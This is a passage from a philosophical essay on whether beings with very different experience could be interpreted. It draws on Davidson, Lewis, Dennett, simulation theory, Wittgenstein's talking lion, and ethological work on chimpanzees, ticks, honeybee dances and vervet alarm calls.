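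It is hard to see how knowing the speaker's experience would settle what "gavagai" refers to. A rabbit and its visible undetached parts look the same, so the translator could know exactly how the scene looked to the speaker and still not know which of them the word referred to.

Lewis accepts that the meanings of individual words may be indeterminate in this way. He accepts that beliefs and desires may be too when no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He offers no argument for this view and calls it his credo. Dennett thinks rival interpretations could be about equally good, but that this hardly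 matters in practice for beings as complex as people.

Dennett's reason applies to other beings too. A thermostat's few states could also control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that they are about heat. If we give it eyes that recognise shivering people, let it learn that it is in Winnipeg in December, and have it shop around for fuel, far fewer interpretations will fit. This suggests that more interpretations fit a being that does little than one that does a great deal, whatever either experiences. Such indeterminacy is also the opposite of what step 4 predicts, because no available interpretation fits an uninterpretable being.

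### Davidson on creatures that do not speak

Davidson held that a being without language has no beliefs. The PhilArchive summary of his 1982 paper "Rational Animals" begins with the claim that neither a snail nor a week-old infant is a rational creature. If he was right, a dog's owner does not interpret the dog in his sense, and cases of people understanding animals would not be evidence about interpretation.

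Davidson doubted that a dog has any definite thought, partly because beliefs are precise. If a dog chases a cat up a maple and barks at the foot of it, we cannot say whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the maple or that it went up the tree. The course notes *Donald Davidson: 'Rational Animals'* cite Wittgenstein's earlier, related point that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects this to happen tomorrow.

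People's thoughts are often indefinite too. In Dennett's example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer has no number in mind, but we don't conclude that he wants nothing. Language allows people to have far more specific beliefs and desires, and it may be necessary for thoughts about next Tuesday. A dog could have none of these thoughts and still believe that the cat is up there. Chalmers adds that a mouse's map-like representation of places can be accurate or inaccurate even if no sentence captures exactly what it represents.

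Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out what she considers Davidson's strongest argument. A creature with desires, hopes or fears must also have beliefs. To have beliefs, it must have the concept of a belief, and to have that concept, it must have language. So a creature without language has no beliefs, desires, hopes or fears.

She replies that the argument depends on what it means to have the concept of a belief. If it means understanding that someone else can believe something false, then children acquire it at about four, according to most developmental psychologists. But two-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they seem to have beliefs without the concept. Some experiments suggest that children acquire the concept before they can talk, in which case it does not require language.

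Davidson may have meant something simpler, that a believer must grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He suggested surprise as the test, because someone who is surprised notices that what they believed was wrong. Roskies answers with an experiment by Karen Wynn, in which five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Roskies concludes that a creature can be surprised without having language. A defender of Davidson could say that the infants noticed something odd about the toys but did not think about their own beliefs. That may well be true, but the same could be said of many adults when something surprises them, and Davidson would then need a different test.

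Roskies also observes that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a silent person. This reply is weaker than her others, because a silent person could speak, but it does show that behaviour other than speech can be evidence of belief. Lewis favoured a method that begins with this wider evidence. The interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, giving his speech no special attention, and only then asks what his words mean. An interpreter could carry out the first stage with an animal that has no words.

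Animals may have reasons for only some of what they do. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that we can often make "patchy sense" of an animal's actions and correctly ascribe reasons to it, even if those reasons are tied to particular contexts. A dog that has a reason to fetch its lead before a walk may not be able to use what it knows about leads for anything else.

Even if Davidson was right about animals, his argument would not support step 4, because it is about language, not experience. A bat that could talk would meet his condition however strange its experience of sonar was, while a creature with exactly our sensations but no language would fail it. An owner persuaded by Davidson would need a word other than "wants" to describe the dog at the door, but could still predict that it will go out when the door opens.

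## Arguments that alien experience would block interpretation

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett all describe interpreters who can manage without knowing what another being's experience is like, but real interpreters may rely on their own experience. Suppose someone sees a being circling a grain shed and concludes that it wants food and is looking for a way in. The observer has been hungry and has found doors locked, and may be relying on those memories without noticing.

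### Putting oneself in another's place

In 1986 the philosophers Jane Heal and Robert Gordon each proposed that people understand one another largely by simulation. To predict what a friend will do, people imagine being in the friend's situation and see what they themselves would decide. Alvin Goldman later worked out a detailed version, in which the interpreter gives herself pretend versions of the other person's beliefs and desires. She feeds them into the mental process she uses to make her own decisions, then ascribes the resulting decision to the other person instead of acting on it. She will go wrong if she lets in something she knows and the other person doesn't.

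Goldman took an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Two men share a car to the airport and arrive thirty minutes after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, but the other left only five minutes ago. Kahneman and Tversky asked people which man would be more upset, and 96% chose the man who had just missed his flight. It seems more likely that they imagined missing each flight than that so many people have a theory about how frustration varies with the number of minutes by which someone misses a flight.

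If people interpret others like this, very different experience looks like a serious obstacle:

1. We interpret others by simulating them.
2. To simulate a being, we must produce in ourselves states similar to its own.
3. We cannot produce states similar to those of a being whose experience is very different from ours.
4. So we cannot interpret such a being.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience), offers a deeper reason to accept something like the first premise. Bailey (2011) explains in *Kinds of Life* that Husserl thought everyone's understanding of other conscious lives starts from their own. On his view, I take myself as the norm for understanding other people, and we take human beings as the norm for understanding animals, which we see as "variants" of ourselves. To understand a dog's life, we have to leave out parts of our own experience,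 such as theoretical thought. But we don't infer that the dog has a mind by comparing its body with ours. We perceive it as a perceiving creature straight away, because we have perceiving bodies too. Husserl called this *Einfühlung*, or empathy.

We might have no basis for interpreting a creature whose body is very different from ours. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey came close to this conclusion about bees and ants. He thought that we understand vertebrates fairly well because their bodies have the same basic organisation as ours, but that the inner life of an insect is "a totally strange world for us".

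The argument is weakest at its second premise, which doesn't say which states have to be similar. Heal's version of simulation, which she calls co-cognition, requires only that the interpreter think about the same things as the other being. If the being knows that the grain is behind the door and that the door is shut, the interpreter can work out what it will conclude by reasoning from those two facts, without sharing any of its sensations. Goldman's account of how we predict decisions is much the same. A person can pretend to want a moth, and to believe that there is one two metres ahead, without pretending to have sonar.

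Goldman pointed to patients with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, who felt little fear and also had trouble recognising it in other people's faces, which suggests that we recognise a feeling by reproducing it. But in 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that one such patient had not been looking at people's eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fearful faces as well as other people did.

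People born unable to feel pain provide a more direct test. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked some of them to judge other people's pain. The participants knew about as well as anyone else how much various injuries would hurt, and were just as ready to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim showed no visible or audible reaction, they rated the pain lower on average than other people did, and their ratings varied more. So an interpreter can recognise a feeling she has never had, but she may underestimate it when the other person's behaviour doesn't show it.

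Similarly, Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2009 that adults blind from birth, who could not have simulated seeing, used the same brain regions as sighted adults when thinking about what characters in stories had learned by sight.

According to theory theory, the main rival to simulation, people understand others by relying on general knowledge about minds. They know, for example, that someone facing an open window can find out what is on the other side, and that a person in pain protects the injured part. A blind person can learn all this from other people. An interpreter can also learn patterns that apply to only one being. If the being at the shed always flattens itself against the ground before it runs away, she can treat the flattening as a sign of fear, even if no human does this. She would need to check that it also flattens itself when something threatens it and not, say, when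 it is about to sleep.

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought he could study animals as subjects without empathy. He worked out what counted as prey or a mate for an animal from its sense organs and what it responded to. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty replied that Uexküll was using empathy without knowing it, since otherwise he would have found only physiological processes and no behaviour. Merleau-Ponty may be right that a zoologist has to see an animal as a subject before asking what it is doing, but that is a very general kind of empathy. Uexküll could discover what an animal hunted without knowing what anything was like for it.

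Bailey suggests that the traditional division between "higher" and "lower" animals reflects how familiar they are to us, which is a matter of degree and can change as we get to know them. She says she can't tell whether a snake is threatening her or trying to seduce her, but someone who has kept snakes for twenty years presumably can. Simulation therefore gives us reason to expect that a very alien being would be hard to interpret and that we would miss some of its feelings entirely, but not that we would be unable to interpret it at all.

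### When experience decides what a thought is about

An interpreter who reasons from the same facts as another being must still be right about which facts it has in mind. Philosophers call the way a thought or perception is about something "intentionality". Some hold that it ultimately depends on phenomenal character, and they call this phenomenal intentionality.

In a 2002 paper, "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality", Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that experience can be about things by its own nature, without any causal contact with them. They ask you to imagine a creature whose experience has always been exactly like yours, though it may be only a brain in a vat. When you seem to see a red apple on a table, so does the creature. Each experience is accurate only if there is an apple there, even if the creature has never been near an apple.

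Horgan and Tienson think that what it is like to have a thought depends on what the thought is about. Someone who hears "visiting relatives can be boring" may take it to be about relatives who visit or about going to see them, and hearing it is a different experience in each case. They also think that having a thought about rabbits is different from having a thought about undetached rabbit parts. If so, they have an answer to Quine's puzzle about which of these "gavagai" refers to, because what it is like for the speaker to think about the scene may differ between the two translations even though the scene looks the same.

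One argument has three premises. The first is that what a being's thoughts are about depends on their phenomenal character. The second is that we cannot know what that character is if the being is very different from us. The third is that nothing else we could find out, such as what the being does or what causes its states, would settle what its thoughts are about. If all three are true, we could not know what the being thinks, however well we predicted its behavior.

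In his account of interpretation, Lewis described Karl's evidence in physical terms, as light and sound reaching his body. Adam Pautz argues in "Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory" (2021) that interpretation should start from what Karl experiences. On Pautz's view, Karl's experiences have their content independently of any interpreter, and Karl's beliefs and desires are those that make best sense of his behaviour given those experiences. If Pautz is right, someone who doesn't know what the being at the shed experiences doesn't fully know what evidence it has.

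One problem is that we can often find out about a thing without knowing what it depends on. A bath's temperature depends on how its molecules move, but people could tell hot baths from cold ones long before anyone knew about molecules. Similarly, even if a belief's content depends on experience, we may be able to work out that content from what the believer does. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third premise, that no other evidence would settle the matter.

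Experience alone doesn't seem to determine what a thought is about. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person there could have had exactly the same experiences as a person here. Yet Putnam argued that the two would have meant different liquids by "water". Horgan and Tienson accept that thoughts have content that depends on the thinker's surroundings, as well as the content that experience provides. An interpreter can discover the first kind by testing the liquid in the river, whatever the being's experience is like.

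People can also share a thought while having different experiences. A sighted carpenter and one blind from birth can both believe that a table is square, though one has looked at it and the other has felt its corners. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could say that the content of the thought depends on the experience of thinking that the table is square, which might be the same for both. But then an alien sense would give us no reason to expect alien thoughts. We would need a separate reason to believe that the being's experience of *thinking* was unlike ours.

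Uriah Kriegel's theory in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) limits the argument in another way. Kriegel thinks that only experiences are about things in their own right. An unconscious state, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is in France, is about whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to be about. Nearly all of a person's beliefs are unconscious at any moment, so even on a theory that puts experience first, interpretation may play a large part in determining what a being believes.

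Knowing the structure of an alien's experience could not, by itself, make up for not knowing its quality. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell, that we learn almost nothing about a collection of things if we are told only that some relations give it a certain structure, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit. For example, if we know only that an alien has four experiences that all differ from one another equally, they could be the smells of four poisons or the voices of four relatives.

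Structure is much more useful when we also know the causes. Backhaus and colleagues knew which coloured disc corresponded to each point on their map of bee colours, so they could use the map to say which colours a bee was likely to confuse. If we found that each of the alien's four experiences occurred only near a different relative, and that the alien groomed three of these relatives and avoided the fourth, we could start to ascribe to it beliefs about which relative was there.

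We might still be unable to say exactly what the alien believed about how a relative sounded, as with the smell of the grain in the shed. The argument from phenomenal intentionality therefore supports the conclusion that interpretation would partly fail.

### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein apparently denied that we could understand an alien if it could tell us what it was thinking. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote in a text first published in 1953 as part of *Philosophical Investigations*. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, describes this as one of Wittgenstein's most quoted remarks and one of the least understood.

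Many people take Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a talking lion to be about private experience. On this reading, a speaker's words for sensations and feelings get their meaning from the speaker's experiences. A lion's experiences are very different from ours, so we couldn't know what it meant even if it spoke in sentences. Sandis quotes a critic who reads Wittgenstein this way and objects that lions do communicate, and that Wittgenstein would have known better if he had got off his couch and watched some animals.

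Wittgenstein is unlikely to have held this view, because he argued at length against its first premise. In the same book, he imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could still use the word if the boxes contained different things, or if some were empty, so the contents play no part in what the word means in their language. By the same reasoning, if a lion used a word as we use "hungry", before meals and not after them, we could translate it without knowing how hunger feels to a lion.

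Some philosophers think Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion is about ways of living. According to Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, a lion's natural behaviour is so far from ours that none of its noises could count as speech. Hans-Johann Glock takes Wittgenstein to mean that if lions had a complex language of growls and roars, we could never learn it. Both interpretations use Wittgenstein's term "form of life", and philosophers disagree about what he meant by it. Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life and Ways of Living*, argues that there is a single human form of life that includes many forms of human life. All people take it for granted that they need air and sleep, feel pain, and use language, but only some take it for granted that there is a God, or that a chicken's entrails can reveal the future.

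The argument about ways of living would then be that understanding a language requires sharing enough of its speakers' life, and that we do not share enough of a lion's. This argument need not mention experience, since a lion with human sensations would still live like a lion, and a being with very strange sensations might live much as we do, keeping shops and burying its dead. It also leaves open how much sharing is enough. We may share too little with lions to understand their jokes but enough to understand a warning to stay away from a carcass.

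Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, thinks that both groups miss the point by reading the sentence on its own. Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand the lion, not that we could not understand its language. He also held that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them. In an earlier manuscript, he wrote that the lion becomes enigmatic to us "through a certain kind of behaviour". In a later one, he wrote that even if someone expressed everything that was "within him", we would not necessarily understand him.

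Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that understanding others means seeing what is going on inside them. If that idea were right, a lion that put all its thoughts into words would no longer puzzle us. But if it baffled us that a male lion took over a pride and killed the previous male's cubs, hearing him announce that he was about to do so would hardly help.

Given the manuscripts, Schroeder's reading is the most convincing, and it undermines any use of the remark to support step 4. On the private-experience reading, something hidden inside the lion prevents us from understanding it, whereas on Schroeder's we would be puzzled even if nothing were hidden. A biologist could reduce the puzzle without looking inside the lion's mind, by explaining that lionesses become ready to mate again sooner after losing their cubs. That explains why such behaviour evolved, but not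 what reason, if any, the lion has.

Wittgenstein also applied this to people. He wrote that a traveller can master the language of a strange country and still not understand its people. He added that the reason is not that the traveller doesn't know "what they are saying to themselves". In one notebook, he gives the example of how Englishwomen seem to Europeans.

He also asked whether we might learn to predict someone's reactions and still not understand him. Schroeder illustrates this with a Monty Python sketch in which a salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". Customers can predict this perfectly after a few tries, but it makes no sense to them because they can't see anything he might want to achieve by it. If everything a being did was like this, the being would be uninterpretable, however regular its behavior.

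Schroeder points out that we may be able to predict what someone will do, and see why it is reasonable given what they want, yet still be unable to imagine doing it ourselves. Someone who hears a joke in bad taste can know what the joke was and that it was meant to be funny, but be unable to play along. In a sense, they don't understand the person who told it. Sandis (2015), in *'If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats'*, similarly distinguishes understanding people's words from understanding the people, which requires understanding a whole life.

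We would probably lack this kind of affinity with a very alien being, and might live beside it for years without ever feeling at ease. But we can interpret someone without affinity, as we do when we work out what the joker believes and intends. The lion example gives us reason to expect difficulty, and perhaps some behaviour that we never make sense of.

### Concepts beyond our reach

In a magazine article, Sandis, in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, adds that animals may have concepts that humans lack, because to share a concept is to share a form of life. Very different experience might also give a being concepts that we could never acquire. This leads to another argument against interpretation:

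1. A being with very different experience would have concepts that we cannot acquire.
2. To say what a being believes, we need the concepts involved in the belief.
3. So we could not say what this being believes.

The conclusion applies to all of the being's beliefs only if all of them involve such concepts. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we cannot make sense of that possibility. People often describe conceptual schemes as points of view on the world, and he argued that points of view can differ only if we can plot them on a common map, which means they are not completely incomparable. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, claimed that the Hopi language involved a view of the world that could not be "calibrated" with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

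Davidson assumes that a being with a completely alien scheme would have a language we could not translate at all. One suggestion is that we could still recognise it as a language because it organises the world, or the speaker's experience. But a person who organises a closet arranges the shirts and shoes in it, and would be at a loss if told to organise only the closet itself. A language likewise has to pick out particular things, such as losing a button or feeling warm. Davidson thinks a language that picked these out would have to be very like our own.

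Another suggestion is that an alien scheme fits all the evidence its speakers could ever have. Davidson argues that this means only that what they say is true. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable", so we would need to understand what it is for sentences to be true in a language we could not translate.

He thinks that we can't, and he takes his reason from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski held that an acceptable theory of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences, a statement of when that sentence is true. A theory for German must imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence into English. For the being at the shed, we might write that "vesh" is true if and only if the door is shut. If we could not translate "vesh" at all, we would have nothing to write after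 "if and only if".

One could try to show that an untranslatable language is possible by using an intermediate language. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly.

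Davidson then considers languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose that a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, goes by and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" differently, but he could have made a mistake. Davidson argues that whenever others seem to think differently from us, we can attribute the difference to their concepts or to their beliefs, and no evidence can force us to attribute it to their concepts. We can make sense of a local failure of translation only because we have successfully translated most of what surrounds it.

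Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson was committed to the view that we must be able to conceive of everything that exists. He called this a form of idealism and found it "crazily self-important" at first sight. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) sets out Nagel's argument. People who never developed beyond the mental age of nine would never understand many of the truths that we understand. There could also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and they might understand truths that we never could.

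Nagel imagines people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. One of them takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are things that he and others like him will never be able to understand. We can see that there are. Another of them would therefore be wrong to tell him that his suspicion made no sense, and it is hard to see why our own position should be different.

Edward objects that Nagel only explains why his view is intuitive and does not answer Davidson's argument from Tarski. He also thinks Davidson can accept truths beyond our understanding. Suppose a child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show it on the board. The child knows every word in the explanation but can't follow it, and never will. Superior beings might similarly say things that we could translate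 into English word for word and still not understand.

This is a good defence of Davidson for beings who are merely cleverer than we are, but it works less well for beings with senses we lack. The child already has the concepts of a king and a move, but English has no word for the way a moth sounds to a bat. English speakers could borrow one from a talking bat, as they borrowed "umami" from Japanese. They would then have a translation of sorts, but they could never learn what the word described by having the experience, as they can with umami.

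The nine-year-olds are also a poor example for the argument from alien experience, because they see, hear and feel as other people do, and lack certain concepts because their intelligence is limited. Nagel's example therefore supports the claim that some concepts may be beyond us, but not the first premise, that different experience would put concepts beyond us. Support for that premise has to come from cases like the bat, where the concepts most clearly out of reach are concepts of the experiences themselves.

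Other philosophers have tried to show that alien languages are possible. Timothy Williamson imagined superintelligent Martians whose language humans mostly cannot understand, and concluded that Davidson's position ties truth to human abilities. Mantykoski (2006) defends Davidson against this in *Untranslatable Languages*. Gäb (2018) argues in *Realismus und unübersetzbare Sprachen* that an untranslatable language could exist but that nobody could recognise it as one. This seems a reasonable compromise, because Davidson's strongest points concern what we could ever judge, and conclusions about what can exist require a further step.

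Matti Eklund's 2024 book, *Alien Structure*, defends the possibility of very alien languages. His main argument, which is plausible, is that it would be a miracle if every possible language were of a kind already familiar to us. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells its opening story, in which an explorer meets aliens whose language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives. The explorer teaches them our language, and they reply that they find it incredible that reality could contain what our sentences require. But the explorer must then have been able to tell when the aliens were paying attention, when they had understood, and that they were astonished.

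Concepts we cannot grasp might also matter little in practice. Hofweber (2017), in *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, compares us to integers that can think. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always produces another integer, so they might never suspect that fractions exist. Facts that we cannot represent might be hidden from us in the same way, and irrelevant to everything except the question of what reality as a whole is like. If an alien thought about such facts only when doing metaphysics, we could still interpret its everyday behavior, such as eating.

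If a being constantly relied on considerations we couldn't grasp, we would notice that we kept getting things wrong about it. Even then, we might understand a good deal. A child watching a chess game may not see why a position is lost, but can still know that both players wanted to win and that one resigned because she thought she couldn't. The child can also explain why she looks glum.

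## How ethologists interpret animals

People who work with animals have to interpret them every day and can be seriously injured if they guess wrong. Some kept careful records, so we can check what they relied on and whether they needed to know what the animals' experience was like.

### The chimpanzees at Yerkes

One of the best records is *Emotion In Man And Animal* (1946) by Donald Hebb, a psychologist who worked at the Yerkes Laboratories of Primate Biology. The laboratories then kept 30 adolescent and adult chimpanzees. The staff had watched all but two of them daily for 6 to 19 years and kept a diary on each animal from its birth or arrival.

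Hebb reports that researchers at Yerkes spent two years trying to describe differences in temperament among chimpanzees without using words taken from human life. They recorded exactly what the adults did, hoping that objective differences would emerge, but got "an almost endless series of specific acts" in which nobody could find any order. People who used ordinary words for emotions and attitudes could describe each animal quickly and easily. Newcomers could handle the animals safely only if they had heard these descriptions. Hebb gives no count of injuries, so this is testimony rather than experimental evidence, though the people giving it had good reason to care whether the descriptions were accurate.

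Hebb defines emotion so that the staff's descriptions don't depend on guesses about how the chimpanzees felt. By an emotion he means a state of the nervous system that observers infer from behaviour and that makes certain kinds of action more likely. Someone who says "Bimba is angry" is then summing up how Bimba has been behaving and predicting that she may attack, without claiming anything about what anger is like for her, or whether it is like anything. Hebb also argues that even in people no distinctive conscious event corresponds to each emotion. That claim is much more doubtful, but his findings about chimpanzees don't depend on it.

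The staff used their words fairly exactly. They spoke of fear when a chimpanzee avoided a particular object or place, perhaps violently. They called a chimpanzee nervous when it was temporarily easier to startle than usual, and shy when it avoided people or chimpanzees it did not know well, but not those it did. To tell that a chimpanzee backing away from a stranger is being shy, an observer also has to know that it would not back away from its keeper.

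Two females, Bimba and Pati, show how much the history mattered. The staff regarded Bimba as friendly but quick-tempered, and called her attacks anger. They thought Pati hated people, and called her attacks hate. At first Bimba's attacks seemed open and provoked and Pati's stealthy, but this difference disappeared when the staff kept a record. Bimba had made more unprovoked attacks than Pati, perhaps because people went near Bimba more often, and fairly often she had acted friendly until someone came within reach.

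The staff still agreed that all of Bimba's attacks were due to anger. She differed from Pati in how she behaved the rest of the time. Bimba responded to people and encouraged them to pet her, while Pati had a long history of vicious attacks and made few efforts to be friendly. So the staff's emotion words did convey information, but about years of behaviour. The staff were wrong about their own evidence, since they thought they could see the anger in the attack.

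The staff declined to name an emotion for some animals. Kambi had been in the colony as long as Bimba, but her behaviour was so inconsistent that the caretakers called her a "screw-ball" and left her aggression unexplained. Shorty, who had been there for two years, became violent when people approached, then calmed down almost at once if they let him examine their skin or clothes. Nobody was willing to say what his attitude was. Frank was known as exceptionally trustworthy until he spent two or three minutes getting a good grip on an attendant's forearm, in an apparently friendly way, and then bit it. The staff discussed this repeatedly but never settled on an explanation.

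These refusals are good evidence that the staff were not simply projecting human feelings onto the animals, since someone doing that would soon have found an explanation for Shorty's behaviour too. The refusals also count against step 4 of the argument, that very different experience makes a being impossible to interpret. Bimba, Kambi and Shorty were all chimpanzees, and there is no obvious reason to think Kambi's experience was further from ours than Bimba's. But the staff could make sense of Bimba and not of Kambi, because only Bimba's behaviour formed a pattern they recognised.

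Hebb says that the staff named an emotion only when they already knew the long-term pattern from people. This is a limitation, because if a being's whole life followed patterns unknown in humans, its keepers might regard it as they regarded Kambi, at least at first.

Interpreters can learn unfamiliar signs, though, as Hebb did with a chimpanzee called Soda while testing which objects frightened chimpanzees. He fed each chimpanzee at the front of its cage, opened a box containing the object for 30 seconds, and then fed the chimpanzee again. In early trials Soda fled from the same things as other chimpanzees. Later she took the food, walked unhurriedly to a spot about ten feet away, and sat watching the infants next door. On any one trial she might have been bored, but she did this only when the box was there, and the staff knew that she scared easily. Twice the lid dropped by accident, making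 a sudden but not loud noise, and she jumped back more sharply than she usually did at such noises. Hebb concluded that she was afraid. Watching infants is not a sign of fear in humans or in chimpanzees generally, so he could only have learned what it meant from Soda herself.

Chimpanzees' obvious resemblances to people were often misleading. A chimpanzee may scream because food is coming, and the sputtering noise it makes with its lips sounds derisive but is usually friendly. Its hair rises in both rage and fear. Hebb says that he began to recognise human emotional patterns in chimpanzees only after several weeks of observation, and that he grew more convinced of them for months afterwards.

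### Leaving experience out

Hebb used emotion words in a sense that did not refer to experience, but Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology, preferred not to use them. In 1951 he wrote that nobody can observe subjective phenomena objectively in animals, so "it is idle either to claim or to deny their existence" (Jamieson and Bekoff, 1993, *On Aims and Methods of Cognitive Ethology*). He applied this even to hunger. He did not deny that animals have feelings, and he later conceded that his view of science was narrow. The other main founder, Konrad Lorenz, thought empathy was important for understanding animals and wrote about their love, jealousy and anger.

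Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour: what causes it, how it helps the animal survive, how it evolved, and how it develops in the individual. Black-headed gulls, for example, carry broken eggshells away from the nest after a chick hatches. In the early 1960s Tinbergen and his colleagues laid out gull eggs, some with a broken shell close by, and predators took more of the eggs that had a shell next to them. This explains why gulls evolved to remove shells, but it isn't an interpretation in the sense used here, because it doesn't depend on any gull wanting to hide its nest.

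Neural and evolutionary explanations leave some ordinary questions about animals unanswered. Jamieson and Bekoff say that if someone asks why a dog called Grete barked at the postman, it may not help much to describe her neural pathways or to say that barking at intruders helped her ancestors survive. The questioner probably wants to know whether Grete took the postman for a threat or hoped he would play.

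Jakob von Uexküll, whose work Merleau-Ponty accused of relying on empathy, did treat animals as subjects. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), he tried to reconstruct an animal's *Umwelt*, the part of its surroundings that it perceives and acts on. His most famous example was the tick, which waits on a branch, blind and deaf, for a mammal to pass. The smell of butyric acid from the mammal's skin makes it let go. Touching hair makes it run about, and warmth makes it start to burrow in. Hardly anything else around it affects it.

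Uexküll says he does not ask how butyric acid smells to the tick. He compares the tick to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake. To understand the gourmet's behavior, we need to know that raisins matter to him, but not how they taste to him. Uexküll does draw some conclusions about the structure of an animal's experience. He argues, for instance, that a fly's eye has so few visual elements that the world must look much coarser to a fly than to a person.

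Uexküll's method depends on our being able to detect whatever the animal detects. He describes an animal's *Umwelt* as a piece cut out of the surroundings as humans perceive them. In his example, a tick drops from its branch when it smells butyric acid, which chemists can identify. If the tick responded to something we couldn't detect, it would seem to drop for no reason, and we would need a new instrument, as researchers did with bats.

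The tick is also a very easy case because it responds to only three cues, in a few ways. It is closer to Dennett's thermostat than to a dog, and it makes little difference whether we say it wants blood.

### Working out what signals mean

Honeybees do much more than ticks, and scientists have worked out some of what they tell each other. A forager that has found food returns to the dark hive and dances on the vertical comb. She runs in a straight line while waggling her body, circles back, and repeats the run. In the 1940s, Karl von Frisch worked out that the straight run indicates the food's direction and distance. The angle between the run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, so if the food is 40 degrees to the right of the sun, the bee runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up. The longer she waggles, the further away the food is, and one second means very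 roughly a kilometre.

Other researchers, led by Adrian Wenner, suspected that bees that followed a dance were just searching for the smell of the food. In 2005 Joe Riley and colleagues tested this by attaching radar transponders to bees that had just followed a dance. They carried some of these bees to another place before releasing them. Those bees flew in the direction and about the distance that the dance had indicated, as if they had started from the hive. They ended up where there was no food, so its smell could not have led them there.

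Von Frisch decoded the bees' dance by matching their movements to the places where he had put food, much as Davidson's interpreter matches "vesh" to shut doors. He did not need to know what it is like to follow a dance in the dark by touch and vibration. But decoding the dance does not show that a bee believes anything about the food or wants her sisters to know about it.

Dennett addressed this kind of question with vervet monkeys. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees. They look up or take cover in bushes at the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs and look down at the snake call. The listeners might have been responding to the predator rather than the call. To test this, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker in Amboseli, Kenya, when no predator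 was present. They reported in 1980 that the monkeys mostly responded in the right way for each call.

The playbacks show what listeners do, but not what the caller is trying to achieve. In a 1983 paper, Dennett set out a series of possible descriptions of a vervet, Tom, who gives the leopard call in front of another, Sam. At level zero, leopards make Tom anxious in a particular way and the anxiety produces the call, without Tom wanting anything from Sam. At level one, Tom wants Sam to run into the trees. At level two, he wants Sam to believe there is a leopard. At level three, he wants Sam to believe that Tom wants him to run into the trees. Each level after level one adds another state of mind that Tom has to think about.

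These descriptions make different predictions. If Tom only wants Sam to run, he has no reason to care what Sam already knows. If he wants to inform Sam, he should stop calling once Sam has seen the leopard. Vervets often keep calling long after the whole group has seen the predator. Cheney and Seyfarth also tested macaque mothers, who called no more when their young hadn't seen a danger than when they had. Both findings support the lower levels.

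One anecdote seemed to favour a higher-order interpretation. When a strange male approached his group, a male vervet monkey called Kitui gave leopard alarms although there was no leopard, and the stranger stayed in his tree. Kitui seemed to want the stranger to believe that a leopard was near. But Kitui then climbed down and walked across open ground towards the stranger, still giving the leopard alarm. If he had understood what the stranger was supposed to believe, he would have stayed in a tree. He may have learned only that this call keeps other males away.

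Telling these levels apart doesn't require knowing what it is like for Tom to see a leopard. At the lowest level, "anxiety" can mean an emotion in Hebb's sense, a state that makes a certain call more likely.

Researchers now use computers to find patterns in far more calls than one person could compare. In a 2025 study of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend took 700 recordings and noted more than 300 features of the circumstances of each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They built a map that places calls from similar circumstances close together. The map resembles the quality spaces researchers have made for bee colours, but its distances represent differences in how calls are used, not in how anything looks.

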